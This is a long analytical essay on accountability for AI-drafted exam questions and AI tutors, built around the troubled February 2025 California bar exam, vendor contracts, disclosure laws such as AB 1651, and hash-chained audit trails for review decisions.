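Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. These clinicians presumably had an advantage over exam reviewers because they could compare the note with their memory of the conversation. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. Exam reviewers have the same difficulty noticing a missing topic.

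*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, also found little sign of automation bias. Software was barely better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors don't simply copy whatever a model gives them, but the trial did not plant errors, so it provides little evidence of how many they would catch.

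Better tools may help reviewers catch a model's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). An exam board could easily copy this, although other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that all the models share.

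The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. If people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result, naming a responsible reviewer would itself improve the checking. Certifying bodies could also measure how carefully reviewers check by telling them that each batch contains a few questions with known errors, then counting how many of these they catch and how many sound questions they reject. The second count would supply the false-alarm rate missing in California.

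### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who has responsibility for an automated system without control over it can absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the driver does not take the full force. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that automation had been flying for them. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the system that had left them so poorly prepared.

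An exam reviewer can easily end up in this position. In the warfarin example, the certifying body could point to the overworked reviewer's signature, although that signature mainly shows who was closest to the error. California's expert would have been just as convenient to blame, but the auditors instead faulted the State Bar for hiring only one expert and letting questions bypass him.

Some reviewers have control and don't use it. A nurse who has a week to check 30 questions and approves them unread deserves the blame for any errors in them. A reviewer with too little time can refuse to sign, or sign only for the questions they checked. Certifying bodies should make that easy, for example by putting "not checked" on the form beside "approve" and "reject".

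Akgün and Akgün describe a related institutional failure, the "epistemic placebo", in which oversight looks compliant on paper but lacks at least one of four things: a competent reviewer, a defined process, enforceable consequences or a record that others can audit. One sign they tell auditors to look for is a reviewer with no authority to override the output. The expert's final check in California fits this description. Akgün and Akgün make an exception where an institution has documented the gap and set a deadline for closing it.

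Their advice for clinics with few staff is less convincing. They would accept a log that records only whether someone reviewed each output. Such a log identifies a person to blame without showing whether that person had a real chance to find the error. Asking the reviewer to write down the source that supports the answer takes longer, but it is much better evidence that the reviewer checked the output.

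### How the national bar examiners review questions

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that California shows only what happens when review is rushed. NCBE, California's former supplier, spends up to three years on each question. The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams* (2019) describes the steps. A committee member drafts the question and cites the rule or case behind it. An editor, also a lawyer, checks the citation, the answer key and whether any wrong option could pass as correct. Two outside reviewers, a practising lawyer and a law professor, then assess the question's accuracy, difficulty and fairness.

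The full committee for the subject discusses the question at one of its two yearly meetings. NCBE then pretests the question, and the committee reviews it twice more before it counts toward anyone's score. Hill (2015), in *MBE Test Development*, adds that committees have five to seven members and discuss questions with suspicious results by teleconference before NCBE calculates the final scores.

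The outside reviewers are not always specialists. The California auditors describe 14 experts, two for each subject, who specialise in what they review. But Kane and Southwick (2019), who both worked for NCBE, write that the practising lawyer or judge may have no particular expertise in the subject. This matters less because the committee and the professor supply that expertise, and a non-specialist may be a better judge of what a new lawyer should know.

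The most important difference may be that when NCBE's reviewers reject a question, the editors can offer a replacement from a large stock. California had no such stock. After the exam, ACS could not find one good question among the 25 it had set aside to replace the four it removed because of legal doubts. Reviewers who know that a rejection will leave the exam short of a question are under pressure to repair questions they should discard.

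NCBE's process is hard to judge because the descriptions come from its own staff and committee members, and NCBE publishes no performance figures for individual questions. Pretesting would also remove many bad questions even if the reviewers caught none of them. The process satisfies the five premises far better than California's did, but that assessment is based on its design rather than its results.

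California has since moved closer to NCBE's approach. Under the State Bar of California's *Policy Regarding Eligibility, Recruitment, and Selection of Subject Matter Experts*, revised in August 2025, paid experts check each multiple-choice question with legal sources open. They must cite the source that supports their verdict, and they may not draft or revise questions. These rules address competence and independence well, but the policy sets no minimum time per question and does not let the experts block a question.

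### What reviewing 200 questions would take

Nobody seems to have published how long a proper legal check of one question takes, so any estimate needs assumptions. Suppose a board wants 200 new questions. The Swiss review board approved about half of the model-written questions that reached it, so this board starts with 400 drafts. A panel of six reads them at California's pace of 50 a day and keeps 250. Two experts then independently spend 20 minutes checking each of the 250 against the law. Finally, they spend five minutes rereading each of the 200 chosen questions in its final wording.

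| Step | Calculation | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 8 days × 6 people × 8.5 hours | 408 |
| Two experts per question | 250 × 2 × 20 minutes | 167 |
| Final reading | 200 × 2 × 5 minutes | 33 |
| Total | | 608 |

With 14 experts, two for each subject, each would work about 14 hours. One expert checking everything once would need 100 hours, and nobody would catch that person's mistakes. If everyone were paid $200 an hour, the whole review would cost about $122,000, or roughly 2% of the $5.1 million that the auditors say the February 2025 exam cost. Doubling the time for the experts' first check would raise that to about $155,000. A board that runs a bar exam can afford to review its questions properly, although these estimates leave out drafting, editing and administration.

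Pretesting is harder to arrange. If an established exam has 4,200 candidates and eight versions, each with 25 unscored questions, a board could try all 200 questions in one sitting, with 525 candidates answering each. A new exam has no proven questions to mix the untested ones with, so it needs a separate trial. A board would have to recruit 2,000 volunteers to try the 250 surviving questions in blocks of 50, with 400 people per block.

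The legal check has to come before the trial, because rewording a question afterwards makes its statistics unreliable. In its November trial, California tried out 33 of the 49 questions before their legal check, and as a result 23 of them reached the exam without the expert's first review.

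## What vendors and model developers answer for

A certifying body that uses AI usually has two suppliers, the vendor it hires and the developer whose model the vendor uses. Each supplier's accountability depends largely on what it promised. In California, the State Bar had a detailed contract with Kaplan and a vague one with ACS, and it seems to have had none with OpenAI, whose model drafted ACS's questions.

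### What Kaplan promised

Kaplan's contract was worth $8.25 million over five years and covered multiple-choice questions, essays and practical tasks. According to the State Bar of California (2024), Kaplan also agreed to stop selling exam preparation for California, which kept it from coaching candidates for an exam it had written. Each side agreed to indemnify the other for certain losses, up to $1.65 million.

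The California State Auditor (2026) lists three terms on AI in Kaplan's contract. Kaplan had to follow the US Copyright Office's guidance on ownership of work made with AI. Humans had to conceive and write each question, and Kaplan could use AI only to enhance what a person had already created. Before delivering any work, Kaplan had to disclose how, and how much, it had used AI. *California bar exam plunges to new low amid scandal* (Basick and Moran, 2025) reports that the contract described the expected use as "de minimis". A Kaplan spokesman later told Industry Insider that the company had used no AI in the content it drafted.

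The first two terms seem designed mainly to protect ownership. The lawyer Ryan Abbott explained in the Daily Journal's *State Bar did not mention AI in contracts for February exam* (2025) that US law gives little protection to AI-generated content. The State Bar might therefore have struggled to stop others from copying questions a model had written. But the requirement that humans write first would also have prohibited ACS's method.

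The contract was weaker on content. It set delivery dates and batch sizes, and gave Kaplan ten days to act on comments. The State Bar's chief of admissions told the auditors that Kaplan had met its obligations. The State Bar had never asked for the missing criminal law topics, so it could hardly blame Kaplan for leaving them out.

### What ACS promised

ACS's December 2023 agreement covered statistical services for two exams, plus other research, advice and studies that the State Bar might request. The State Bar relied on that last provision when it had ACS write questions. A November 2024 amendment raised ACS's pay but still did not mention question writing or AI. The Daily Journal put the total value of ACS's agreements at $502,000.

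Katie Moran, the law professor who had criticised ACS's double role, read the contracts and saw two possible explanations. Either the State Bar had planned for ACS to write questions but left this out of the contract, or it had never planned this and gave the job to a firm without the expertise. The auditors' account mostly supports the second explanation, although staff had discussed drafting with AI in May 2024.

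Lawyers disagreed about whether a contract at that time should have covered AI. Abbott told the Daily Journal that AI clauses were increasingly common, but Jeremy Evans, who had chaired a California lawyers' task force on AI, said they were not yet commonplace. The State Bar had less excuse than most buyers, because it had put AI terms into Kaplan's contract only weeks before it first asked ACS for questions.

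ACS could therefore argue that it broke no promise, since its contract set no standard for questions and no rule on AI. That defence is reasonable in a contract dispute, but it is weaker coming from testing specialists, who should know that legal questions need a legally qualified writer. ACS could have declined the work or asked for written terms.

The auditors recommended that a manager approve any request for services outside a contract's scope. The State Bar agreed and began revising its procurement manual. But the approval would have to come from someone outside the admissions office, because the director of admissions received the email asking ACS for questions and her approval would have added little.

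### One firm in too many roles

ACS wrote questions for the exam. It also designed the process for checking questions, ran the panels and reported their verdicts. After the exam, it analysed the answers, chose which questions to score and suggested a passing score. In March 2025 the State Bar signed another agreement, worth $204,000, for an extensive evaluation of the exam and its scoring.

Basick and Moran called it "a blatant conflict of interest" for ACS to validate questions it had written. ACS does not seem to have replied publicly, but the State Bar did. It told the Los Angeles Times that the validation process "is not a subjective one" and that the same statistical limits apply to questions from any source, according to Industry Insider's *California Supreme Court Seeks Answers About Bar Exam's Use of AI*.

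The State Bar of California was partly right. ACS removed every question with negative discrimination, including six of its own, and anyone with the data could check that. But ACS then chose eight more questions to drop, using targets that the State Bar described as goals. All eight came from Kaplan or the first-year exam bank. In criminal law, which was already down to the 25 questions the State Bar wanted, ACS dropped a bank question with a discrimination of 0.04 and kept one of its own with 0.03.

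There are innocent explanations. The bank question was harder (30% of candidates answered it correctly, compared with 55% for ACS's question), and ACS's question may have been the only one on its topic. A random pick of eight from the remaining 183 questions would include none of ACS's own about a third of the time. ACS's liaison told the auditors that keeping some flagged questions gave the best coverage and reliability. The State Bar's legal expert had also doubted the dropped question's accuracy, though ACS apparently didn't know that yet.

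So the figures are poor evidence of favouritism, but a biased choice could have produced the same figures, and the State Bar had no second firm to tell the difference. Normally the statistician reports that a question failed, the writer defends it, and the certifying body hears both sides. This doesn't happen when one firm both writes the questions and analyses the results. Even an honest firm may be too ready to explain away bad results for its own questions.

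The State Bar did not keep ACS's roles separate, although it had been more careful about conflicts elsewhere. Kaplan had to leave the California preparation market, and even the unpaid panellists had to declare any commercial exam preparation work.

The auditors found that ACS's several roles created an appearance of influence, though they did not find that ACS was biased. The State Bar acknowledged the risk. The auditors recommended that by December 2026 the State Bar separate contractors' responsibilities across the stages of exam development, with independent review and approval, and formally oversee any contractor that still has several roles. In its response, published by the California State Auditor, the State Bar agreed but said it would make the change only if the Supreme Court orders a California exam or a California component of the national one.

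Complete separation may be impractical for a small certifying body with only one statistical adviser. The most important split is between writing a question and deciding whether it counts. Basick and Moran wanted the court to release all 200 questions to independent experts. That would allow a thorough check, but the State Bar could never reuse the questions if the release were public. A second testing firm could recheck the statistics in confidence, and a lawyer could reread the questions the firm doubted.

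### What model developers accept

Large developers' usage policies mostly impose duties on customers. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in education or medicine without human review. It also prohibits tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas without human supervision. Its examples include healthcare and employment but not education.

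Anthropic's September 2025 policy is the most specific, listing professional certification exams and healthcare among its high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the output, and the customer must disclose the use of AI. These requirements apply only when the output reaches consumers, not when one business supplies another.

None of these policies clearly prohibits what ACS did, because ChatGPT only drafted the questions and panels of lawyers reviewed them. Anthropic's disclosure rule comes closest, but ACS used a different company's model. A vendor that delivers questions to a licensing body also may not count as serving consumers, even though candidates eventually read the questions. By contrast, a certifying body that let a model score exams and fail candidates with no human check would probably breach OpenAI's policy. The rules on medical advice matter less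 for clinical training, since a simulated patient doesn't advise anyone about their own health.

Developers promise little about the content their models produce. In their standard terms, they warn that output may be wrong and leave the customer to check it. Business terms usually include an indemnity against copyright claims, which could help if a model copied a question from a textbook, but not if the model's answer key was wrong. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users limited its liability to $100 or the previous year's payments, whichever was greater, so the limit for someone who had paid $20 a month for a full year was $240.

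A developer cannot check an exam it does not know about, which is a good argument for limiting its liability. But only the developer can say whether it recently changed the model, what weaknesses its tests found, and whether it keeps confidential prompts and trains on them. It is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for answering these questions accurately, even if the vendor and the certifying body answer for the exam.

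In Bovens's terms, a usage policy makes the customer the actor and the developer the forum. Candidates have no part in this relationship, and suspending the customer's account, which is the usual penalty, would not correct anyone's score. There appears to be no public case of a developer penalising an exam vendor or certifying body. Developers can change their policies at short notice, so a certifying body signing a contract in late 2026 should check the current version and keep a copy.

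### Clauses that would have helped

Meazure Learning, the company that delivered the exam on screen, promised in its contract with the State Bar to keep its platform available 99.982% of the time, which allows about ten seconds of failure in 16 hours. In the State Bar's survey after the exam, 53% of respondents reported crashes. The contract gave the State Bar grounds to sue, but it did not protect candidates, because nobody tested the platform properly beforehand.

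The table lists clauses for a contract with an AI vendor. Some of the failures involved ordinary software, but they could happen just as easily with a model.

| Clause | What it would require | Failure in California |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted models | Written approval of each model, type of account and task | ACS's contract had no terms on AI |
| Provenance | The model version, prompts and editor for each question | The State Bar named ChatGPT, but the auditors called the tool "open-source", which ChatGPT is not |
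| Error threshold | A trial before use, and free replacement of faulty questions | Six of ACS's 29 questions had negative discrimination |
| Notice of changes | Warning of any change to the model or software, and time to retest | The State Bar did not know whether late work on Meazure's platform had caused faults |
| Audit rights | Access to the vendor's logs and staff | Meazure blamed a server crash at Amazon; the State Bar found no outage on Amazon's public status page and received no evidence of one |
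| Indemnity | Payment for refunds and repeat exams, backed by insurance | Refunds and fee waivers cost the State Bar at least $4 million in revenue |
| Exit | A right to cancel if the trial fails or a regulator refuses approval | The State Bar owed Kaplan $2 million for 2025 even if it went back to NCBE's questions |

The exit clause might have mattered most, because a right to cancel would have made it easier to withdraw. The State Bar of California signed with Kaplan before the Supreme Court had approved the new exam. In September 2024 its staff urged the Committee of Bar Examiners to go ahead, and the State Bar listed the $2 million among the consequences of not doing so. NCBE's questions for February would have cost about $324,000, but the in-person exam they required would have cost roughly $2.4 million more to run than Meazure's.

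An error threshold needs careful drafting because batches of questions are often small. Suppose a contract lets the certifying body reject any batch of 29 questions in which three or more have negative discrimination. A vendor with a true fault rate of 20% would fail about 95% of the time, but a good vendor with a rate of 5% would also fail about 18% of the time by chance. It is therefore sensible to respond to a failure by replacing the faulty questions and running another trial, and to save financial penalties for repeated failures. The trial also needs enough candidates for the discrimination figures to be reliable.

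A small vendor that agrees to an indemnity may still be unable to pay for a failed exam, so the clause should require insurance. Kaplan's cap of $1.65 million was well below the revenue the State Bar lost, though most of that loss came from the software failures rather than the questions.

### Can a small certifying body get these terms?

One objection is that a board with a few hundred candidates can't dictate terms to a national testing company, let alone to OpenAI. California's experience partly supports this. The State Bar had 4,200 candidates at one sitting but was still in a weak position with Kaplan, its only valid bidder, and agreed to pay half the cost of any copyright lawsuit by NCBE, up to $6.75 million over the life of the contract. It also had little choice of exam delivery companies, because Pearson VUE dropped out and Prometric had less capacity than Meazure and charged much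 more. A buyer's bargaining power seems to depend at least as much on the number of suppliers as on the buyer's size.

But weak bargaining power does not explain the gaps in ACS's contract. The State Bar never amended that contract to cover question writing, and Kaplan had accepted terms on AI despite its stronger position. A small board should insist on clauses about permitted models and provenance, which are a small burden for an honest vendor because it mainly has to keep records and hand them over. The board may have to compromise on indemnities and free replacement questions, which could be expensive for the vendor.

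A small board has almost no influence over a model developer, but its vendor can reduce the need for it. The vendor can choose a service that keeps the model at a fixed version for the whole project. It can also use its own computers to run an open-weight model, a trained model that its developer has published for others to use. The developer then cannot change that copy or see the confidential questions.

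Accreditors could spare small boards much of the bargaining with vendors. NCCA already expects accredited programmes to audit regularly how AI affects their decisions and to take reasonable precautions against copying other people's work. If it also published standard contract terms and asked programmes to explain any departure from them, a vendor with many accredited clients would have a strong reason to accept the terms. A licensing board that needs no accreditation could still copy them, and a vendor that already met them for other clients would find it harder to refuse.

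## Disclosure, records and outside audits

The records a contract requires a vendor to keep do candidates little good if no outsider ever sees them. A certifying body can open its use of AI to scrutiny by telling candidates about it, keeping records from which someone could reconstruct each decision, and letting an independent person inspect those records. Telling candidates is the easiest of these, but nobody can verify a notice without records to check it against.

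### California's two disclosure laws

California's SB 253, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires the Committee of Bar Examiners to give notice if anyone uses AI to write bar exam questions or grade the exam. The law does not say when or where the notice must appear, or how much detail it must give. It also makes the committee responsible for the notice, although State Bar staff did not tell the committee about the use of ChatGPT in 2024.

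Another part of SB 253 might have done more to prevent the failures of the February 2025 exam. The Committee must now give 18 months' notice before it changes the vendor or creator of the multiple-choice questions, and two years' notice before it allows a remote exam. The State Bar signed with Kaplan only six months before the exam and turned to ACS even later.

The second law, AB 1651, is more precise. The governor signed it on August 22, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1651* (2026), which reproduces the text. It covers the bar exam, the first-year exam and the exam for experienced attorneys. The State Bar must post a notice on its website 60 days before any exam with content that a generative model produced "in whole or in part", including answer keys and scoring rubrics. Study materials with such content need a notice on the cover if the State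 Bar publishes or endorses them. Both duties apply even if a person has revised the content. For training material, NCCA asks accredited programmes to document AI's role but not to tell the public.

If AB 1651 had applied to the February 2025 exam, the notice would have been due on December 27, 2024, two weeks before the State Bar finalised the questions and eight weeks after its last chance to buy NCBE questions. The notice could not have prevented the exam's problems, but candidates would have known about the AI-drafted questions four months earlier than they did, and the Supreme Court could have asked about them before the exam.

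The original bill covered all exam content. The State Bar objected that it would not know whether outside suppliers had used AI. Diane Dixon, the bill's author, agreed to limit it to content developed "by or at the explicit direction of the State Bar", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026). ACS's questions would still be covered because staff had asked for them, but NCBE's probably would not be. In July 2026, a few days after the audit appeared, the Supreme Court approved the move to NCBE's national exam, so NCBE is due to write most of California's exam from July 2028. If that plan holds, the law will mainly affect the first-year exam and any separate California component.

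The State Bar's objection is reasonable, but a buyer can ask its suppliers whether they used AI. Kaplan's contract had required it to disclose any use of AI before delivering its work. Legislators could have told the State Bar to ask every supplier the same question and publish the answers, including any refusal to answer.

### Should candidates be told?

California Civil Liberties Advocacy supported AB 1651, arguing that a law licence gives access to a livelihood and that applicants have due process rights. The group wrote that when the state uses automated tools in licensing, "the public deserves to know". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026), which quotes the group, lists no opponents. The Assembly passed the final version of the bill by 72 votes to 0.

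The argument from trust seems sound, because candidates who discover AI use afterwards, as in California, will wonder what else they were not told. The right to challenge a result is a weaker argument for this particular law, since the notice doesn't have to identify the questions and candidates generally cannot see them again.

A better argument for the duty to publish is that it forces people inside the organisation to talk to each other. Before the State Bar posts a notice, someone has to ask the admissions office and its contractors whether they used a model. In 2024 no rule required anyone to ask or to report. A false notice would also be a clear breach by an identifiable organisation, which is easier to pursue than a failure of communication.

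The first argument against disclosure is stigma. Candidates may distrust a sound question because a model drafted it, and a board that expects this reaction may avoid AI even where it would help. A warning about AI also would not lead most readers to think of the known faults in the February exam's AI-drafted questions, which were statistical rather than legal. Legislators themselves seem to have expected the wrong fault. The Assembly committee's analysis, written three months before the state audit, illustrates the danger with a lawyer's brief in which ChatGPT had fabricated 21 of 23 quotations.

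The label is also too broad. An exam would carry the same notice about AI-generated content whether an expert asked a model for one wrong option and rewrote it or a contractor let a chatbot draft 29 questions. If most exams soon involve some AI, candidates will see the notice on most exams and learn nothing from it.

Exam security is a less convincing objection. Wang and colleagues found that the topic affected the similarity of generated questions far more than the choice of model did, so naming the model would probably reveal little about the questions. A board should still not publish its prompts or say which topics the model covered.

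Most of these problems arise because the notice has to contain so little. Suppose the State Bar had written: "ChatGPT drafted 29 of the 200 questions. Panels of lawyers reviewed all of them. We tried 11 of them in an earlier exam." This would have been true, and a reader could have worked out that 18 of the questions had never been tried on anyone. Under AB 1651, "This exam contains AI-generated content" would apparently be enough. The law also sets no penalty and assigns nobody to check the notice. I would still rather have the law, but a board that wants to earn trust should publish the more detailed notice.

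### An audit trail for one exam question

An outsider would need a record of where each question came from to check even that short notice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological log that combines technical facts, such as the model's version, with human decisions, such as who approved its use. Each entry has 11 standard fields and an optional signature.

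The format is meant for organisations that train or deploy models, so an exam board would have to adapt it slightly. The table shows an adapted version for the warfarin question from the first section, at the point where the model proposed "sudden severe headache" as a wrong option. All the entries are invented.

| Field | What it records | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | A unique label for the entry | W-0412-02 |
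| Timestamp | Date and time | March 3, 2026, 10:14 |
| System | The software involved | Question-writing tool |
| Actor | The person or program that acted | A. Ruiz, question writer |
| Event type | What happened | Wrong options drafted |
| Model ID | The exact model and version | Model M, version of January 12 |
| Dataset ID | The source material, with its edition | Anticoagulant guideline, 2025 |
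| Deployment ID | The set-up in which the model ran | Secure account, settings no. 4 |
| Details | Anything else needed to reconstruct the event | The prompt; six options proposed, three kept, one of them "sudden severe headache" |
| Previous hash | A fingerprint of the entry before | 7c1e… |
| Current hash | A fingerprint of this entry | b94a… |
| Signature (optional) | Proof of who wrote the entry | Certifying body's digital signature |

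The two fingerprints make tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one letter changes the code completely. If rₙ is the content of entry n, its fingerprint is hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry. If someone later changes "three kept" to "two kept" in an entry, anyone who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at that entry.

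A person who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last few entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamping services as stronger protection. An exam board could get similar protection by sending its latest fingerprint to its accreditor every week. The accreditor would learn nothing about the questions, but the board could no longer change or delete entries covered by those fingerprints without being caught.

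### Decisions as well as drafts

The more useful part of the proposal for exam boards is its treatment of decisions. Ojewale and colleagues define three kinds of entry for people to fill in. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver permits an exception to the normal controls, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each names the person responsible and gives the reason or statement, what it applies to, and any conditions. The warfarin question might have this history:

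| Date | Entry | Person | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Wrong options drafted | Question writer | The model's six proposals and the three kept |
| March 9 | Attestation | Reviewer | "Only one defensible answer"; no source cited; one of 300 questions that afternoon |
| March 10 | Risk waiver | Exam manager | No second review, because of the deadline |
| March 12 | Approval | Exam director | Question may count toward scores |
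| June 20 | Incident | Complaints officer | Candidate argues that headache is also correct |

An investigator who had only the reviewer's signature would probably blame the reviewer. One who had this log would also ask the manager why the second review was dropped and the director why the question counted at all. The log doesn't settle who was at fault because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail establishes the order of events but not what caused what.

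The State Bar's records were much thinner. The California State Auditor found nobody still at the Bar who could say who had decided that ACS should write questions. An approval entry would have preserved that person's name after the people involved had left. If nobody had been willing to sign one, the gap would have been visible before the exam. The decision to let 23 questions skip the expert's review would have required someone to sign a risk waiver stating that preserving the trial statistics mattered more than a legal check.

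A board could build such rules into its software. Ojewale and colleagues suggest sector-specific versions of the format, such as one that requires approval before a model goes into use. A version for exams could block a question from loading unless it has a legal check or a signed waiver.

People can leave things out of the log. The fingerprints protect what is recorded, but they can't reveal a chatbot session that an expert ran at home and never mentioned, and they don't make an attestation true. Logs also put staff at risk of surveillance, which Ojewale and colleagues warn against. Reviewers who know that managers count their minutes per question may leave each question open longer without reading it more carefully.

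The workload should be manageable for exams, since 200 questions with eight entries each would need 1,600 entries, many of them recorded automatically. Logging tutors and simulated patients is harder, because a busy system could produce millions of entries, most of them about students' private conversations. For such systems, Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging summaries and fingerprints and keeping the full text under stricter control. They have built a small working version, which shows only that the software is feasible. They leave to future research whether auditors would use such logs and whether organisations would behave differently because of them.

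### What the state audit could reach

Even good logs are of little use for accountability unless someone outside the organization has the power to demand them. The state audit of the February 2025 exam shows what an auditor with that power can do. SB 47, a 2025 law, ordered the audit and required it to cover contracts, the running of the exam, the use of AI, and costs. California's Government Code lets the State Auditor examine public bodies' records and issue subpoenas, so the State Bar could not decline.

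The audit's main advantage was that it did not depend on the State Bar's own account. The Supreme Court had already received statistics on the AI-drafted questions, but it had to rely on what the State Bar told it. The auditors found the 23 questions that had skipped the expert's review by checking the State Bar's statements against emails, contracts and the tracking sheet for the questions.

The auditors questioned ACS's liaison but did not interview anyone at Meazure Learning or see its internal documents. They explained that the law required an audit of the State Bar, which should have had all the necessary records, and that the State Bar and Meazure were in litigation. The State Bar pointed to this omission in its response. It accepted every recommendation but disagreed with some of the findings. Because of the lawsuit, it would not explain its objections, so the public cannot tell how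 serious they are.

The audit was also slow. It appeared on July 9, 2026, more than 16 months after the exam, and by then the State Bar had held two more exams. The auditors' main contact on the questions was the analyst who had managed their development, and his former managers had left. He may have been reliable, but it would have been better to check his memory against a complete log. Delay and poor records made each other worse, because when few decisions are written down, an audit depends more on people who may leave before it begins.

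A special law and a team of seven auditors are realistic for the bar exam of the largest American state, but a private board that certifies a few hundred specialists a year will probably never face anything similar. Its practical alternative is an inspection by its accreditor or by an independent specialist it hires.

### California's new laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that may make outside AI auditors easier to find. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

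Neither law appears to require a certifying body to have its exam audited. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law's framework, which takes effect in January 2027, as voluntary, although StateScoop refers to "new audit requirements". AB 1405 is mainly about the auditors. A 2025 version would have set minimum standards for AI audits that other state laws require, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would also have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. The responsible state agency expected that version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

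A board could still use these laws voluntarily. For example, a board that wanted to score essays with a model could hire a registered auditor to test whether the model favours long answers or treats some groups of candidates unfairly. The register would give a small board some assurance that the auditor was qualified and independent.

Exam boards need someone to audit the whole process, from the plan of topics to the final scores. An audit of the model alone would have been much less useful for the State Bar's February 2025 exam. ChatGPT could have passed a general assessment and the exam would still have gone wrong, because the State Bar had too little time, one legal expert and no rule for reporting decisions. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires yearly independent audits of major AI developers, but an auditor who inspects a developer's safety practices will not notice that an exam question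 about confessions has two defensible answers.

### What would an auditor measure?

Such an auditor would have few established measures to work with. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found four persistent gaps:

1. Writers call for human oversight without specifying what the reviewer checks, when, with what information and with what authority.
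2. There are no shared measures of accountability. Researchers measure models' errors but rarely whether oversight or redress works.
3. Technical researchers and governance researchers largely work separately.
4. Few studies test whether the proposed mechanisms work in practice.

The second gap matters most for an exam audit. An auditor can calculate a question's discrimination in a standard way, but has no standard measure of whether a reviewer actually checked the question. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest indicators such as review time and the share of outputs that reviewers override. These are easy to collect but ambiguous. If reviewers reject 2% of a model's drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking them carefully. Planting a few known errors in each batch would help an auditor tell the difference.

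Their own framework, LAAF, divides accountability into four layers: the model and its origins, the application built on it, human oversight, and governance with redress. Each layer has named parties who must answer for it. They describe LAAF as "a synthesis of the surveyed evidence rather than a validated artefact", which is fair. They also compare it with 14 other frameworks and find that only LAAF meets all seven of their criteria. This is weak evidence in its favour because they chose the criteria and scored the frameworks themselves, without an independent second rater.

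LAAF may still be useful as a checklist. Chaturvedi and colleagues propose asking, for each known failure, which layer would have caught it and which record would have let someone reconstruct it. For California, the answers would be human oversight, if the expert's final check had come earlier, and governance, if the switch to ACS had required a signed approval. Chaturvedi and colleagues caution that published accounts can't prove what a layer would have caught, so the exercise suggests where to look but does not validate the framework.

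LAAF also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. That assumption suits exam questions, but not an AI tutor or simulated patient that answers a student directly.

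## Responsibility for models in clinical training

An AI tutor writes a new answer for each student, so a medical school can't read every answer in advance the way a certifying body can read every exam question.

Errors that a language model tutor makes in private conversations are harder to find than errors in a textbook. Suppose a textbook gives a wrong dose, 200 students read the page, and each has a 2% chance of noticing the mistake and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If a tutor tells one student the wrong dose, the chance is 2%. The publisher can correct the textbook for everyone, but the tutor's student may use the wrong dose in a hospital years later, when nobody is likely to connect it with the tutor.

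Training is more forgiving than an exam in that a student's other teachers, supervisors or books may correct a model's mistake before it matters. The likelihood of this depends on what the model is doing.

### Tutors

There is little evidence on how often trainees learn something false from a model. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed research on hallucinations, which are plausible statements or references that are false or unsupported. They searched four databases, found 2,051 records and kept 21 sources. Only five were empirical, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. None of the five appears to have measured what trainees learned from a model's mistakes.

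Li and colleagues tested eight AI systems in four clinical pharmacy scenarios, and 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a drug). Only one system noticed that a patient's sex did not fit the diagnosis. Heydari and Alavi list the small sample of cases as a limitation, and the systems are now old. But omissions are a particular problem in teaching, because a student can look up a dose that an AI tutor gives but has nothing to prompt them to look for a warning it leaves out.

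A tutor built on a specialised medical model is not necessarily safer. In another of the five studies, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9%, while MedGemma, a medical model, scored 61.9%. Having the model retrieve approved text before it answers seems more promising. In a test with 150 urology questions, a model with retrieval gave better responses than the same model without it in 88.5% of cases, and it declined to answer a question about an invented disease. The 88.5% figure does not measure accuracy, because the better of two responses can still be wrong.

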